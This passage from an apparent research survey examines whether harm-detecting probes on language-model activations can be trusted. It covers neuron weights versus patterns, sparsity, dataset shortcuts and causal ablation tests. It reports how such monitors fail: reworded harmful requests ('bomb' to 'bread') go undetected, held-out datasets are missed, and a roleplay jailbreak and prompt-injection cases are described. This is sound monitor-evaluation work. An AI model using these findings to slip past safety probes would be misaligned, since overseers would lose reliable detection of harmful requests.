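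This matters for SIREN because Jiao and colleagues cite the L1 penalty as their reason for treating large weights as a sign of relevance. In the simulation, the penalty made the weights a better guide to the signal's location, but they were still much less accurate than the patterns. Haufe and colleagues also point out that sparse weights don't imply a sparse signal. A classifier may use only one of the many channels that contain a signal, or it may need many channels to isolate a signal that is present in one.

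In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) replied that suppressors may be less of a problem than the examples suggest. They added artificial signals to real recordings from electrodes implanted in an epilepsy patient, so they knew which of the 38 usable channels contained a signal. Channels without a signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and these errors disappeared when the signal was strong relative to the noise. A classifier with a sparsity penalty made fewer of these errors than a standard one. They concluded that weights can be trusted "in some cases", but found it hard to say how to recognise those cases. They also acknowledged that they had not varied the correlations between channels, which create suppressors.

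Language models seem to be closer to the bad case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares weights with patterns for 150 probes that predict whether a model's internal state belongs to a successful or a failed attempt at a task. The probes cover 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B. Both are well below the 0.71 in the example with A and B, where half the total weight is on a neuron with no signal. The patterns were almost identical to the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a harm probe, but the mismatch between weights and patterns is caused by correlation between neurons, which has nothing to do with the label.

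*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also finds a practical advantage in using patterns. Its results on Waterbirds, an image dataset, improved steadily as the direction used to specify a concept moved from the probe's weights towards the difference of averages.

### The scale of a neuron

We can check Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's point about strong signals on A and B. If the variance of the shared noise falls from 1 to 0.01, A alone classifies about 93% of texts correctly, and adding B raises that by only one percentage point. But the formula still gives weights of 10 and −10. B's activations shrink along with the noise, so cancelling the remaining noise takes the same weight as before.

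A weight therefore depends on the size of a neuron's activations as well as on its usefulness. If every activation of a neuron were ten times larger, a tenth of the weight would produce the same contributions. The usual remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each neuron's average over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma_i$. The two kinds of weight are related by

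$$w_i^{\text{raw}} = \frac{w_i^{\text{standardised}}}{\sigma_i}.$$

In the example with little shared noise, A's standard deviation over all texts is 0.6 and B's is 0.1, so the standardised weights are 6 and −1. These are a much better guide to how much each neuron moves the score.

Scale also affects which neurons an L1 penalty keeps. Suppose two equally informative neurons have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. To move the score by one point per standard deviation, the first needs a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10, so the second incurs a penalty a hundred times as large. L1 on raw activations therefore tends to keep neurons with large activations. But if it keeps both neurons, the one with small activations ranks far higher by weight. These opposing biases make a ranking of raw weights particularly hard to interpret.

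Jiao and colleagues describe no standardising step for SIREN's layer probes. Their normalisation divides every weight in a layer by the same number, so it leaves differences in scale between neurons unchanged.

Standardising doesn't remove suppressors. With the original shared noise, the standardised weights of A and B are about 11.6 and −10. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a probe on standardised activations for detection, but separately defines a model's "safety direction" as the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe prompts.

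### Two neurons with the same information

Suppressor neurons get large weights without carrying the harm signal. A neuron can also carry the full harm signal and get a weight of zero, which an L1 penalty makes likely.

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe fits best when their weights add up to 2. Since only the sum affects the score, every way of splitting the 2 between them gives the same score on every text. Which split the probe learns depends entirely on the penalty.

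| Weights | Sum | L1 penalty (sum of magnitudes) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the first three rows, and for any other split without a negative weight, so training with L1 has no unique solution here. The solution it returns can depend on the starting values or the order in which the algorithm updates the weights. A reviewer could see the first neuron after one run and the second after another, even though the two probes agree on every message.

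Exact duplicates are rare, but a layer with thousands of neurons often has pairs that carry nearly the same information. The solution is then usually unique, but a slight change in the training texts can move most of the weight from one neuron to the other.

The elastic net breaks the tie by adding a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. For a given total weight, the squared penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so the elastic net gives each duplicate a weight of 1 and keeps both. But splitting the weight this way can make a ranking by weight misleading. If ten neurons share the same information, each gets a weight of 0.2, and a single neuron that contributes less but has a weight of 0.5 would rank above all ten. SIREN's cut-off works on cumulative weight, so it could drop several of the ten just because there are many of them.

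Stability selection trains the L1 probe many times on random subsets of the texts and keeps the neurons that appear in, say, at least 70% of the runs. This filters out neurons that were selected by chance. However, two near-duplicates may each appear in only about half of the runs, and the method then drops both. It also keeps a suppressor such as B, because the probe needs it in every run.

The pattern handles duplicates better because it depends only on how each neuron varies with the score, so it gives the two duplicates the same value whichever of them L1 kept. But it also gives a value to neurons the probe doesn't read. A pattern over a whole layer would no longer be a short list, and it would no longer describe how the probe computed its score. One list cannot reliably give a reviewer both a short account of what the probe reads and a fuller account of where the signal is.

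### How much the selected set varies

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Decodability is Not Causality*, with a probe for true and false statements on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study uses sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons. They trained the probe at several strengths of regularisation, the general term for penalties on the weights, and compared the 30 features with the largest weights from each run. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

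| Regularisation | Jaccard overlap with the unregularised probe | Features in common, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong | 0.07 | 4 |

Changing the penalty strength replaced 26 of the 30 features, but training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer one setting. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that "the features the probe relies on" has no definite meaning without a fixed penalty strength, and therefore left this probe out of their main experiments.

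The result is limited evidence about harm probes because accuracy on the training texts is a weak test. A probe with thousands of weights can often separate those texts perfectly in many different ways. Accuracy on new texts might have favoured one of the settings, but the engineer would learn only which probe predicts best, and the list of features would still be specific to that probe.

For SIREN, Jiao and colleagues varied the threshold $\eta$, the share of each layer's total weight that the selected neurons must cover. At $\eta = 1.0$, the threshold keeps every neuron with a nonzero weight. The figures are average F1 scores.

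| Threshold $\eta$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| 0.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| 0.6 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| 0.9 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| 1.0 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

Keeping every neuron scores 0.7 points lower on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.1 lower on Llama-3.2-1B than using the best threshold. The table also shows that a small subset of neurons is enough for good detection, since the 571 selected on Llama-3.2-1B at $\eta = 0.6$ score within two points of the best result. Jiao and colleagues read the table as evidence that safety-relevant information is concentrated in a sparse subset of neurons. But if many neurons carry overlapping information, many different subsets would be enough, and the table can't rule this out. A comparison with 571 randomly chosen neurons would help, but the published ablations don't include one.

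Jiao and colleagues also widened their search for the L1 penalty strength from four candidate values to seven, which changed the final F1 by less than 0.1 points. They suggest that combining the layers dilutes any instability in the individual probes. The result is reassuring about the detector's performance, but the test did not check whether the probes selected the same neurons. Tiwari and colleagues' experience suggests that the selection could change a great deal while the scores stay the same. The search also picks the best value from each range, so it may have chosen similar penalties both times.

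Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe a related weakness. Researchers commonly rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performs on the top neurons. A strong probe can do well even on poorly chosen neurons, so this method confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. SIREN's F1 scores have the same ambiguity because they reflect both the choice of neurons and the multilayer network that uses them.

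An alternative to using probe weights is to test each neuron on its own. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) examined a common version of this method, which calls a neuron a toxicity "expert" if its AUROC is above 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.50 is chance. By this standard, 11.13% of the neurons in BERT and 18.64% of those in Llama-3.1 were experts. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 reduced the shares to 3.68% and 7.08%, so most of the supposed experts were barely better than chance. Shaik and colleagues concluded that single neurons are unreliable indicators of toxicity.

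Their test measures sensitivity to a cut-off and does not show whether repeated selection would return the same neurons. The criterion also ignores every neuron with an AUROC below 0.50, although one at 0.40 separates the classes as well as one at 0.60, only in the opposite direction. Single-neuron tests can also miss a neuron's role in a probe, which is the reverse of the suppressor problem. Neuron B has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, so this method would correctly identify B as carrying no harm signal, but it would not show that a probe depends on B to reach 94% accuracy.

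### Stable selection

A defender of sparse probes could reply that nobody deploys a probe with a varying penalty. Once developers fix the model, data, standardisation and penalty, retraining may well select the same neurons each time. Weights can be fairly stable under such conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a test in which each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions. Even for the two least similar versions, the weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 on Qwen2.5-7B, though the patterns were more stable, at 0.99.

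If the list changed with every retraining, a moderator could hardly cite it as the reason for a decision, and two users with the same complaint might get different explanations. But a stable list can still be wrong. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the misleading weights in the upper-right corner were "highly stable across repetitions", and a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. The distractor was in every dataset, so every classifier had to cancel it. More data would only make the estimate of B's weight more precise.

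Arbitrary choices can be just as repeatable. If an algorithm always updates the first of two duplicate neurons before the second, it may give the first one all the weight on every run. The selected set would then be stable, even though the second neuron carries the same harm signal.

Retraining on different parts of the same data also doesn't remove what those parts have in common. If the harmful examples came mostly from one source and the safe ones from another, a neuron that responds to the first source's formatting would help the probe in every run. It would have a large weight and a large value in the pattern, because its activation would differ between texts labelled harmful and texts labelled safe.

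## Does the probe detect harm or quirks of its training data?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the training data was put together. A source's formatting or phrasing can be a shortcut. If the harmful texts are mostly blunt demands and the harmless ones are mostly trivia questions, a neuron that responds to demands separates the classes about as well as one that responds to danger. The usual test uses held-out texts from the same sources, so the shortcut works on them too and the accuracy looks excellent.

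### Bombs and bread

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for this weakness in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. On held-out texts from the same two datasets, accuracy was consistently above 98%. They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for two of the models. The harmless training data for all the results shown was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

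| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar texts | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

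In the last two columns, accuracy is the share of requests that the probe flagged. For all seven models, accuracy in these columns was 56 to 99 points lower than on familiar texts. The probes did much better on Dolly, but so would any probe that flags almost no unfamiliar text.

Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the score, so a score can still contain information about harm when accuracy is near zero. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19 to 34% in another. Yet the probes still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones fairly well in the second dataset, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so badly placed thresholds may explain some of the collapse they found.

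They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. On familiar texts, these reached accuracies of 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words, reached 94 to 98%. A classifier can therefore pass the standard test without understanding the text. These results don't show that probes on later layers also rely on counting words, and they didn't compare the probes with naive Bayes on new datasets.

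In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each harmful dataset with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the texts, most of the false alarms disappeared. On the harmless version of AdvBench, the share of texts that the probes correctly passed rose from 24% to 83% for Gemma-3-4B and from 21% to 96% for Llama-3.1-8B.

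The bread result is good evidence that these probes respond to phrasing. The recovery after paraphrase is weaker evidence, because the same kind of probe also labels most unfamiliar harmful texts safe. It may have labeled the paraphrases safe only because they were unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have tested this, but the experiments lacked that control. The rewriting was also rather crude, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and was given examples such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

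Individual words also affect what probes flag. Many of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest contain alarming words. One is a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80% of the 250 prompts.

The language models themselves did far better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether texts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. So even a perfectly faithful explanation of one of these probes would poorly describe how the model itself judges harm. However, Wang and colleagues did not test the models on the bread versions, so we don't know whether the same phrasing would have misled the models too.

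All of these probes were dense, and each was trained on only one harmful dataset, which makes a shortcut especially easy to learn. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better, correctly passing only about 23 to 30% of the rewritten texts. Sparsity is unlikely to help either. An L1 penalty favours whatever separates the training texts with the least total weight, and one neuron that tracks phrasing may need less weight than ten that each carry part of the harm signal.

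### Holding out a whole dataset

Training on many datasets should make any one dataset's quirks less useful to a probe. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email). The benign texts include emails from the energy company Enron.

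Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled texts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on this test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912 on this second test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

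An AUC of 0.912 is still good, and much better than Wang and colleagues' results might suggest, but performance varied widely between datasets. When each was held out, the probe flagged 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. When Fomin held out all the harmful-request datasets together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

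Part of the problem is that the activations can be used to identify which dataset a text came from. A classifier trained to do this was right 89% of the time using ordinary activations and 97% using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing that a text came from one of them is enough to know its label. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the problem, because accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes.

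### Measuring which features are shortcuts

Fomin proposes a way to find the shortcuts among the SAE features. Let $w_j$ be feature $j$'s weight in a probe trained on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after retraining without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is removed but stays near 2.0 when any other is removed, its retention is 0.1. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 count as shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%).

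The shares depend heavily on the threshold. On Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The shares also vary with the number of features examined. At a threshold of 0.5, the share is 25% for the top 20 features and 43% for the top 200. The conclusion that a substantial minority of the important features depend on a single dataset is safer than any one of these percentages.

Features above the retention threshold separated malicious from benign texts better than those below it, and they were active at more even rates across the malicious datasets. Checking only whether a feature is more active on malicious texts would not have been enough to identify the shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least one and a half times as likely to be active on malicious texts as on benign ones, and one of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing.

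However, a feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Retraining can shift weight from one feature to a near-duplicate, which makes the first look like a shortcut whatever it responds to. A feature may also respond to a kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Mosscap, which accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts, supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a password, and all its prompts share the same system message about a secret password. Leaving Mosscap out could therefore remove the weight from a feature that responds to extraction attempts as well as from one that responds to the system message, although only the second is a shortcut.

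High retention doesn't guarantee that a feature detects harm, either. If all the malicious datasets contain mostly commands and all the benign ones mostly questions, a feature that responds to commands will keep its weight whichever dataset is left out.

### Explanations weighted by retention

Fomin breaks one flag into contributions, $z_j w_j$, where $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The flagged prompt asks the model to play ARIA, an AI from a world without restrictions, and explain how to synthesise energetic materials. The two largest contributions come from features labelled as toxic roleplay (15.9) and harmful AI responses (13.4). The third largest (10.8) comes from a feature labelled as non-English or encoded text, although the prompt is in plain English. This feature could well be a shortcut, because one of the training datasets consists of multilingual jailbreaks, but the example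 doesn't include its retention.

The list also leaves out much of what determined the probe's output. Its ten features add up to about 60, but the output of 0.896 corresponds to a score of 2.2, so the remaining features and the constant must have lowered the score by more than 57.

To keep shortcuts out of such lists, Fomin multiplies each contribution by the feature's retention:

$$z_j \, w_j \, r_j.$$

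Suppose a probe flags a harmless office email. The features and numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Activation $z$ | Weight $w$ | Contribution $zw$ | Retention $r$ | Adjusted value $zwr$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of an email | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mention of passwords | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Request for action | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With a constant of −4.0, the score is 1.6, or a probability of 0.83, and the probe flags the email. Without the layout feature, the score would be −2.4 and the email would pass. The adjustment moves the layout from first place to last and puts the mention of passwords at the top, which replaces the actual reason for the flag with one that sounds better. The adjusted values also no longer add up to the score.

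Retention weighting therefore makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the probe, and the loss of faithfulness is greatest when a shortcut caused the flag. A display could avoid this by listing the true contributions and showing retention in a separate column. The reviewer would then see when the probe relied mostly on a feature of doubtful value.

Fomin applied the adjustment to 1,000 texts, and the top 20 features changed for 98.1% of them. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.27, and their replacements averaged 0.99. This confirms that the formula works as designed, since multiplying by a small number lowers a feature's ranking. It does not show whether the new lists are more accurate or more useful. Nobody has yet evaluated them with people, which Fomin leaves to future work.

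### Evidence that shortcuts matter less

Removing all 14 shortcut features on Llama lowered the average AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. On Gemma, setting the 22 shortcuts to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 points. If the probe's success depended on these features, removing them should have changed the results much more. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the probe to do worse on the stricter test than on the ordinary one, and suggests that other features make up for the missing ones.

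If removing the shortcuts hurts performance so little, an engineer could delete them from the probe itself instead of omitting them from its explanations. The list of contributions would then be faithful and free of the known shortcuts. But the features that replace them may carry the same information about the source of the text. In a second experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. Evidently some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, which makes the two hard to separate.

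A probe can also do worse on a new dataset for reasons other than shortcuts. The dataset may contain an unfamiliar kind of attack, or its creators may have drawn the line between harmful and safe differently. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's guard models, describes such labeling differences between benchmarks. One existing guard model fits the Aegis dataset's labels well but is far too strict by OpenAI Moderation's. Labeling differences could explain part of Fomin's gap, but they could hardly explain the probes that missed nearly all of AdvBench.

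SIREN's results are the best evidence for sparse selection. Each of its seven training datasets contains both harmful and safe texts, so the source alone does not determine a text's label. On Think, which contains traces and responses from three reasoning models given harmful prompts, SIREN beat the guard models by an average of 11.2 F1 points at the 8B size. Jiao and colleagues conclude that SIREN captures general features of harm rather than memorising surface patterns.

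Think's prompts were harmful, so its safe and harmful traces deal with similar subjects and a detector cannot separate them by topic alone. But the material was not entirely new to SIREN, which had trained on the training portion of BeaverTails. The prompts came from the test portion of that dataset, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. A detector could also do well by recognising refusals, since the model is likely to have declined to help in a safe trace.

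In a further test, SIREN read the traces as they grew and detected more harmful ones than Alibaba's streaming guard model did at every point measured. That test counted only harmful traces, so it didn't measure false alarms. Jiao and colleagues did not leave out each of the seven datasets in turn or try harmless rewrites. SIREN probably generalises much better than Wang and colleagues' probes, but its scores don't show which of its neurons respond to harm and which to phrasing.

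Good results on held-out data rarely establish what a probe responds to. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each prompt that told the model to classify the input, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on held-out datasets by up to four points. Asking for the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin state that they do not claim their probe detects harmfulness.

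### Removing the shortcut from the training data

A probe has less opportunity to learn a shortcut if the harmless training texts differ from the harmful ones only in the harm. Alibaba did this for its guard models by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues included conversations that resemble a gradually escalating cyberattack but never become malicious.

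Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how much difference this makes. The standard data for injection probes consists of moments when an agent has just read an injection and other moments from the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on this data. They created a clean twin of each attack (the same moment in the same task without the injection) and a look-alike with a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. They trained the same type of probe on six models with and without such examples. The table shows the median percentage of examples that the probes flagged in applications included in their training data.

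| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59 | 95 |
| With twins and look-alikes | 17 | 11 |

Both versions have an AUC near 1.00 on the standard test, so that test could not have shown which was better. In new applications, the improved version flagged only 58% of plainly worded attacks, down from 89%. The earlier version may have caught some of those attacks simply because it flagged so much.

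Matched examples don't remove every shortcut. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained its probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe prompts. On kinds of prompt they had not seen, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they detected something beyond the words. But on a different benchmark, their AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for text alone, and they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

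### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a probe flags "How to make a bomb" because of the words "How to make a". The flag is correct, and a faithful explanation would be that those words caused it. A moderator can't justify the decision with this explanation, because no rule forbids the phrase. But an auditor deciding whether to trust the probe can use it to predict that the probe will also flag bread recipes. If the moderator and auditor were instead given the unfaithful explanation that "bomb" caused the flag, the moderator would be satisfied, but the auditor would miss the problem.

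The auditor most needs a faithful explanation when the probe's test results are good. In familiar texts, the phrase and the harm occur together, so accuracy is high whichever one the probe relies on. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes had a nearly perfect AUC in the usual test but flagged most of the harmless twins. A list of neurons showing that those probes relied on position in the conversation would have exposed the weakness without any twins, if someone could tell what the neurons responded to.

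## How can one test whether the selected neurons matter?

A neuron can have a large weight in a probe and still make no difference to what the language model does. Weights, patterns and retention scores all describe unaltered activations. Testing whether anything depends on a neuron requires changing its activation and observing the result. The meaning of that result depends on the new value, what the result is compared with, and above all whether the experimenter measures the probe's score or the model's behaviour.

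### Ways to change an activation

Zero ablation sets the chosen neurons to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero moves it far outside its normal range, while setting it to an average of 5 removes only the variation between texts.

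In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a source text, saves the chosen neurons' activations, and substitutes them when running the model on a target text. This tests only what differs between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the prompt helps locate those that handle the language. Ablation would disturb both at once. Testing a harm probe this way requires matched pairs, such as a bomb request and a cake request with otherwise the same wording.

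Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction $v$ can be a probe's weights or the difference between two class averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Zhao and colleagues steered their models by adding harmfulness and refusal directions. Since the experimenter can make $\alpha$ as large as they like, steering can push activations well beyond what real text produces.

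### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron is necessary for an outcome if changing the neuron makes the outcome disappear, and sufficient if setting the neuron produces an outcome that was absent. The interventions differ in which of these they test.

| Intervention | Tests |
|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation on a harmful text | Necessity |
| Patching from a harmless text into a harmful one | Necessity |
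| Patching from a harmful text into a harmless one | Sufficiency |
| Steering a harmless text towards harm | Sufficiency |

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose a model refuses only when neuron A detects a dangerous topic and neuron B detects a request for instructions. On a harmful request, replacing either neuron's activation with its value from a harmless request stops the refusal, so both neurons are necessary. Copying only A's activation from the harmful request into a harmless one does not cause a refusal, so A is not sufficient. Now suppose that either neuron alone triggers the refusal. Replacing one activation does not stop the refusal because the other neuron still triggers it, but copying either activation into a harmless request makes the model refuse. Patching in only one direction would therefore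 miss both neurons in one of these two circuits.

Whether a neuron is sufficient also depends on its layer. A late neuron's activation contains the results of earlier layers, so copying it can restore an outcome even if the neuron only passes on what earlier neurons computed.

### Random neurons and broken models

Almost any large change to a model's activations will do some damage, so the usual control is to make the same kind of change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons or directions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this control matters. It tests whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, uses the grammatical information that probes can read from it.

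"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe on BERT's representations to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. It then measured how well BERT still predicted words. In the experiment below, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% right before the removal. All accuracies are in per cent.

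| Property removed | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing grammatical relations does severe damage, but the random control does almost as much because it also leaves only 30 directions. The loss from removing part of speech is smaller but much more informative, since random removal causes a loss of only about 4 points. A probe can detect phrase endings quite well, yet BERT predicts words no worse without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may have already used this information.

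Matching the number of neurons doesn't always make the control fair. If the selected neurons have larger activations than most, overwriting them makes a larger change. A stricter control would also match the size of the change, as some steering experiments do by using random directions of equal length.

The second check is whether the model still works. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses anything, so it would look like a success if one only counted refusals. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer over another, but they warn that it too can change simply because a patch has broken the model. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with near certainty when asked whether a request is harmful. A patch that scrambles the computation would spread the probability over many words and shrink the gap between "Yes" and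 "No", as if the harm judgment had weakened. Looking at each answer's probability separately helps to catch this, as does applying the same edit to unrelated questions and reading the replies.

### Complete and selective edits

Even when a model still writes fluently after an edit, the edit may have left some of the harm information in place or changed the topic along with the harm. Elazar and colleagues found signs of both problems. When they removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, a new probe on a later layer could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. Removing grammatical relations also removed other information. Giving BERT the correct relations back and retraining its output stage restored word accuracy only to 74%.

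Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two concerns into measurements. An edit is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. For a property with two values, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value after the edit. Selectivity compares a validation probe's output for another property before and after, and equals 1 if nothing has changed. The two combine into a reliability score,

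$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S},$$

where $C$ is completeness and $S$ is selectivity. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores poorly on reliability because it is not complete.

The test used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", but not that of "keys". The table gives the final-layer results for three of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting.

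| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (pushes it to the other value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (pushes it, using a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP, the method Elazar and colleagues used, and AlterRep work with the same linear classifiers but change the property differently. AlterRep turns "boy" into something like "boys", which corresponds to a real sentence. INLP is meant to make the subject neither singular nor plural, and English has no such sentence. Canby and colleagues suspect that this explains INLP's low score, partly because the validation probes were never trained on such states and may misclassify them. A harm probe trained on two labels has a similar problem, since its training data contains no text that is neither harmful nor safe. This is a reason to prefer patching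 between matched texts to ablation.

No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did better in layers 10 to 12. These results come from one small model and one grammatical task, and newer methods may do better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on grammatical tasks in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, though selectivity was still harder to achieve on at least one of them.

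### Editing the probe's input or the model's computation

Canby and colleagues use each edited state in two ways. They run the validation probes on it to see what the edit changed, and they put it back into BERT to see whether the choice of verb changes. For a harm probe, the most important distinction is between an edit's effect on what other probes detect and its effect on what the model does.

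In a probe-only intervention, the experimenter extracts activations from the language model, edits them and gives them to the probe. The edit doesn't affect the language model, so the result shows only how the probe's score depends on its inputs. In a forward-pass intervention, the experimenter edits the activations while the model is running, so later layers compute with the new values. If the model then changes its answer to "Could this request cause harm?", or stops refusing, the neurons affect the model's own behaviour.

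Editing neurons can change the probe's flags without changing the model's answers, or the reverse. A probe might rely entirely on neurons that no later layer uses, in which case editing them would change every flag but none of the model's answers. A neuron may also be crucial to the model's harm judgment but have zero weight in the probe because the L1 penalty led the probe to put the weight on a near-duplicate.

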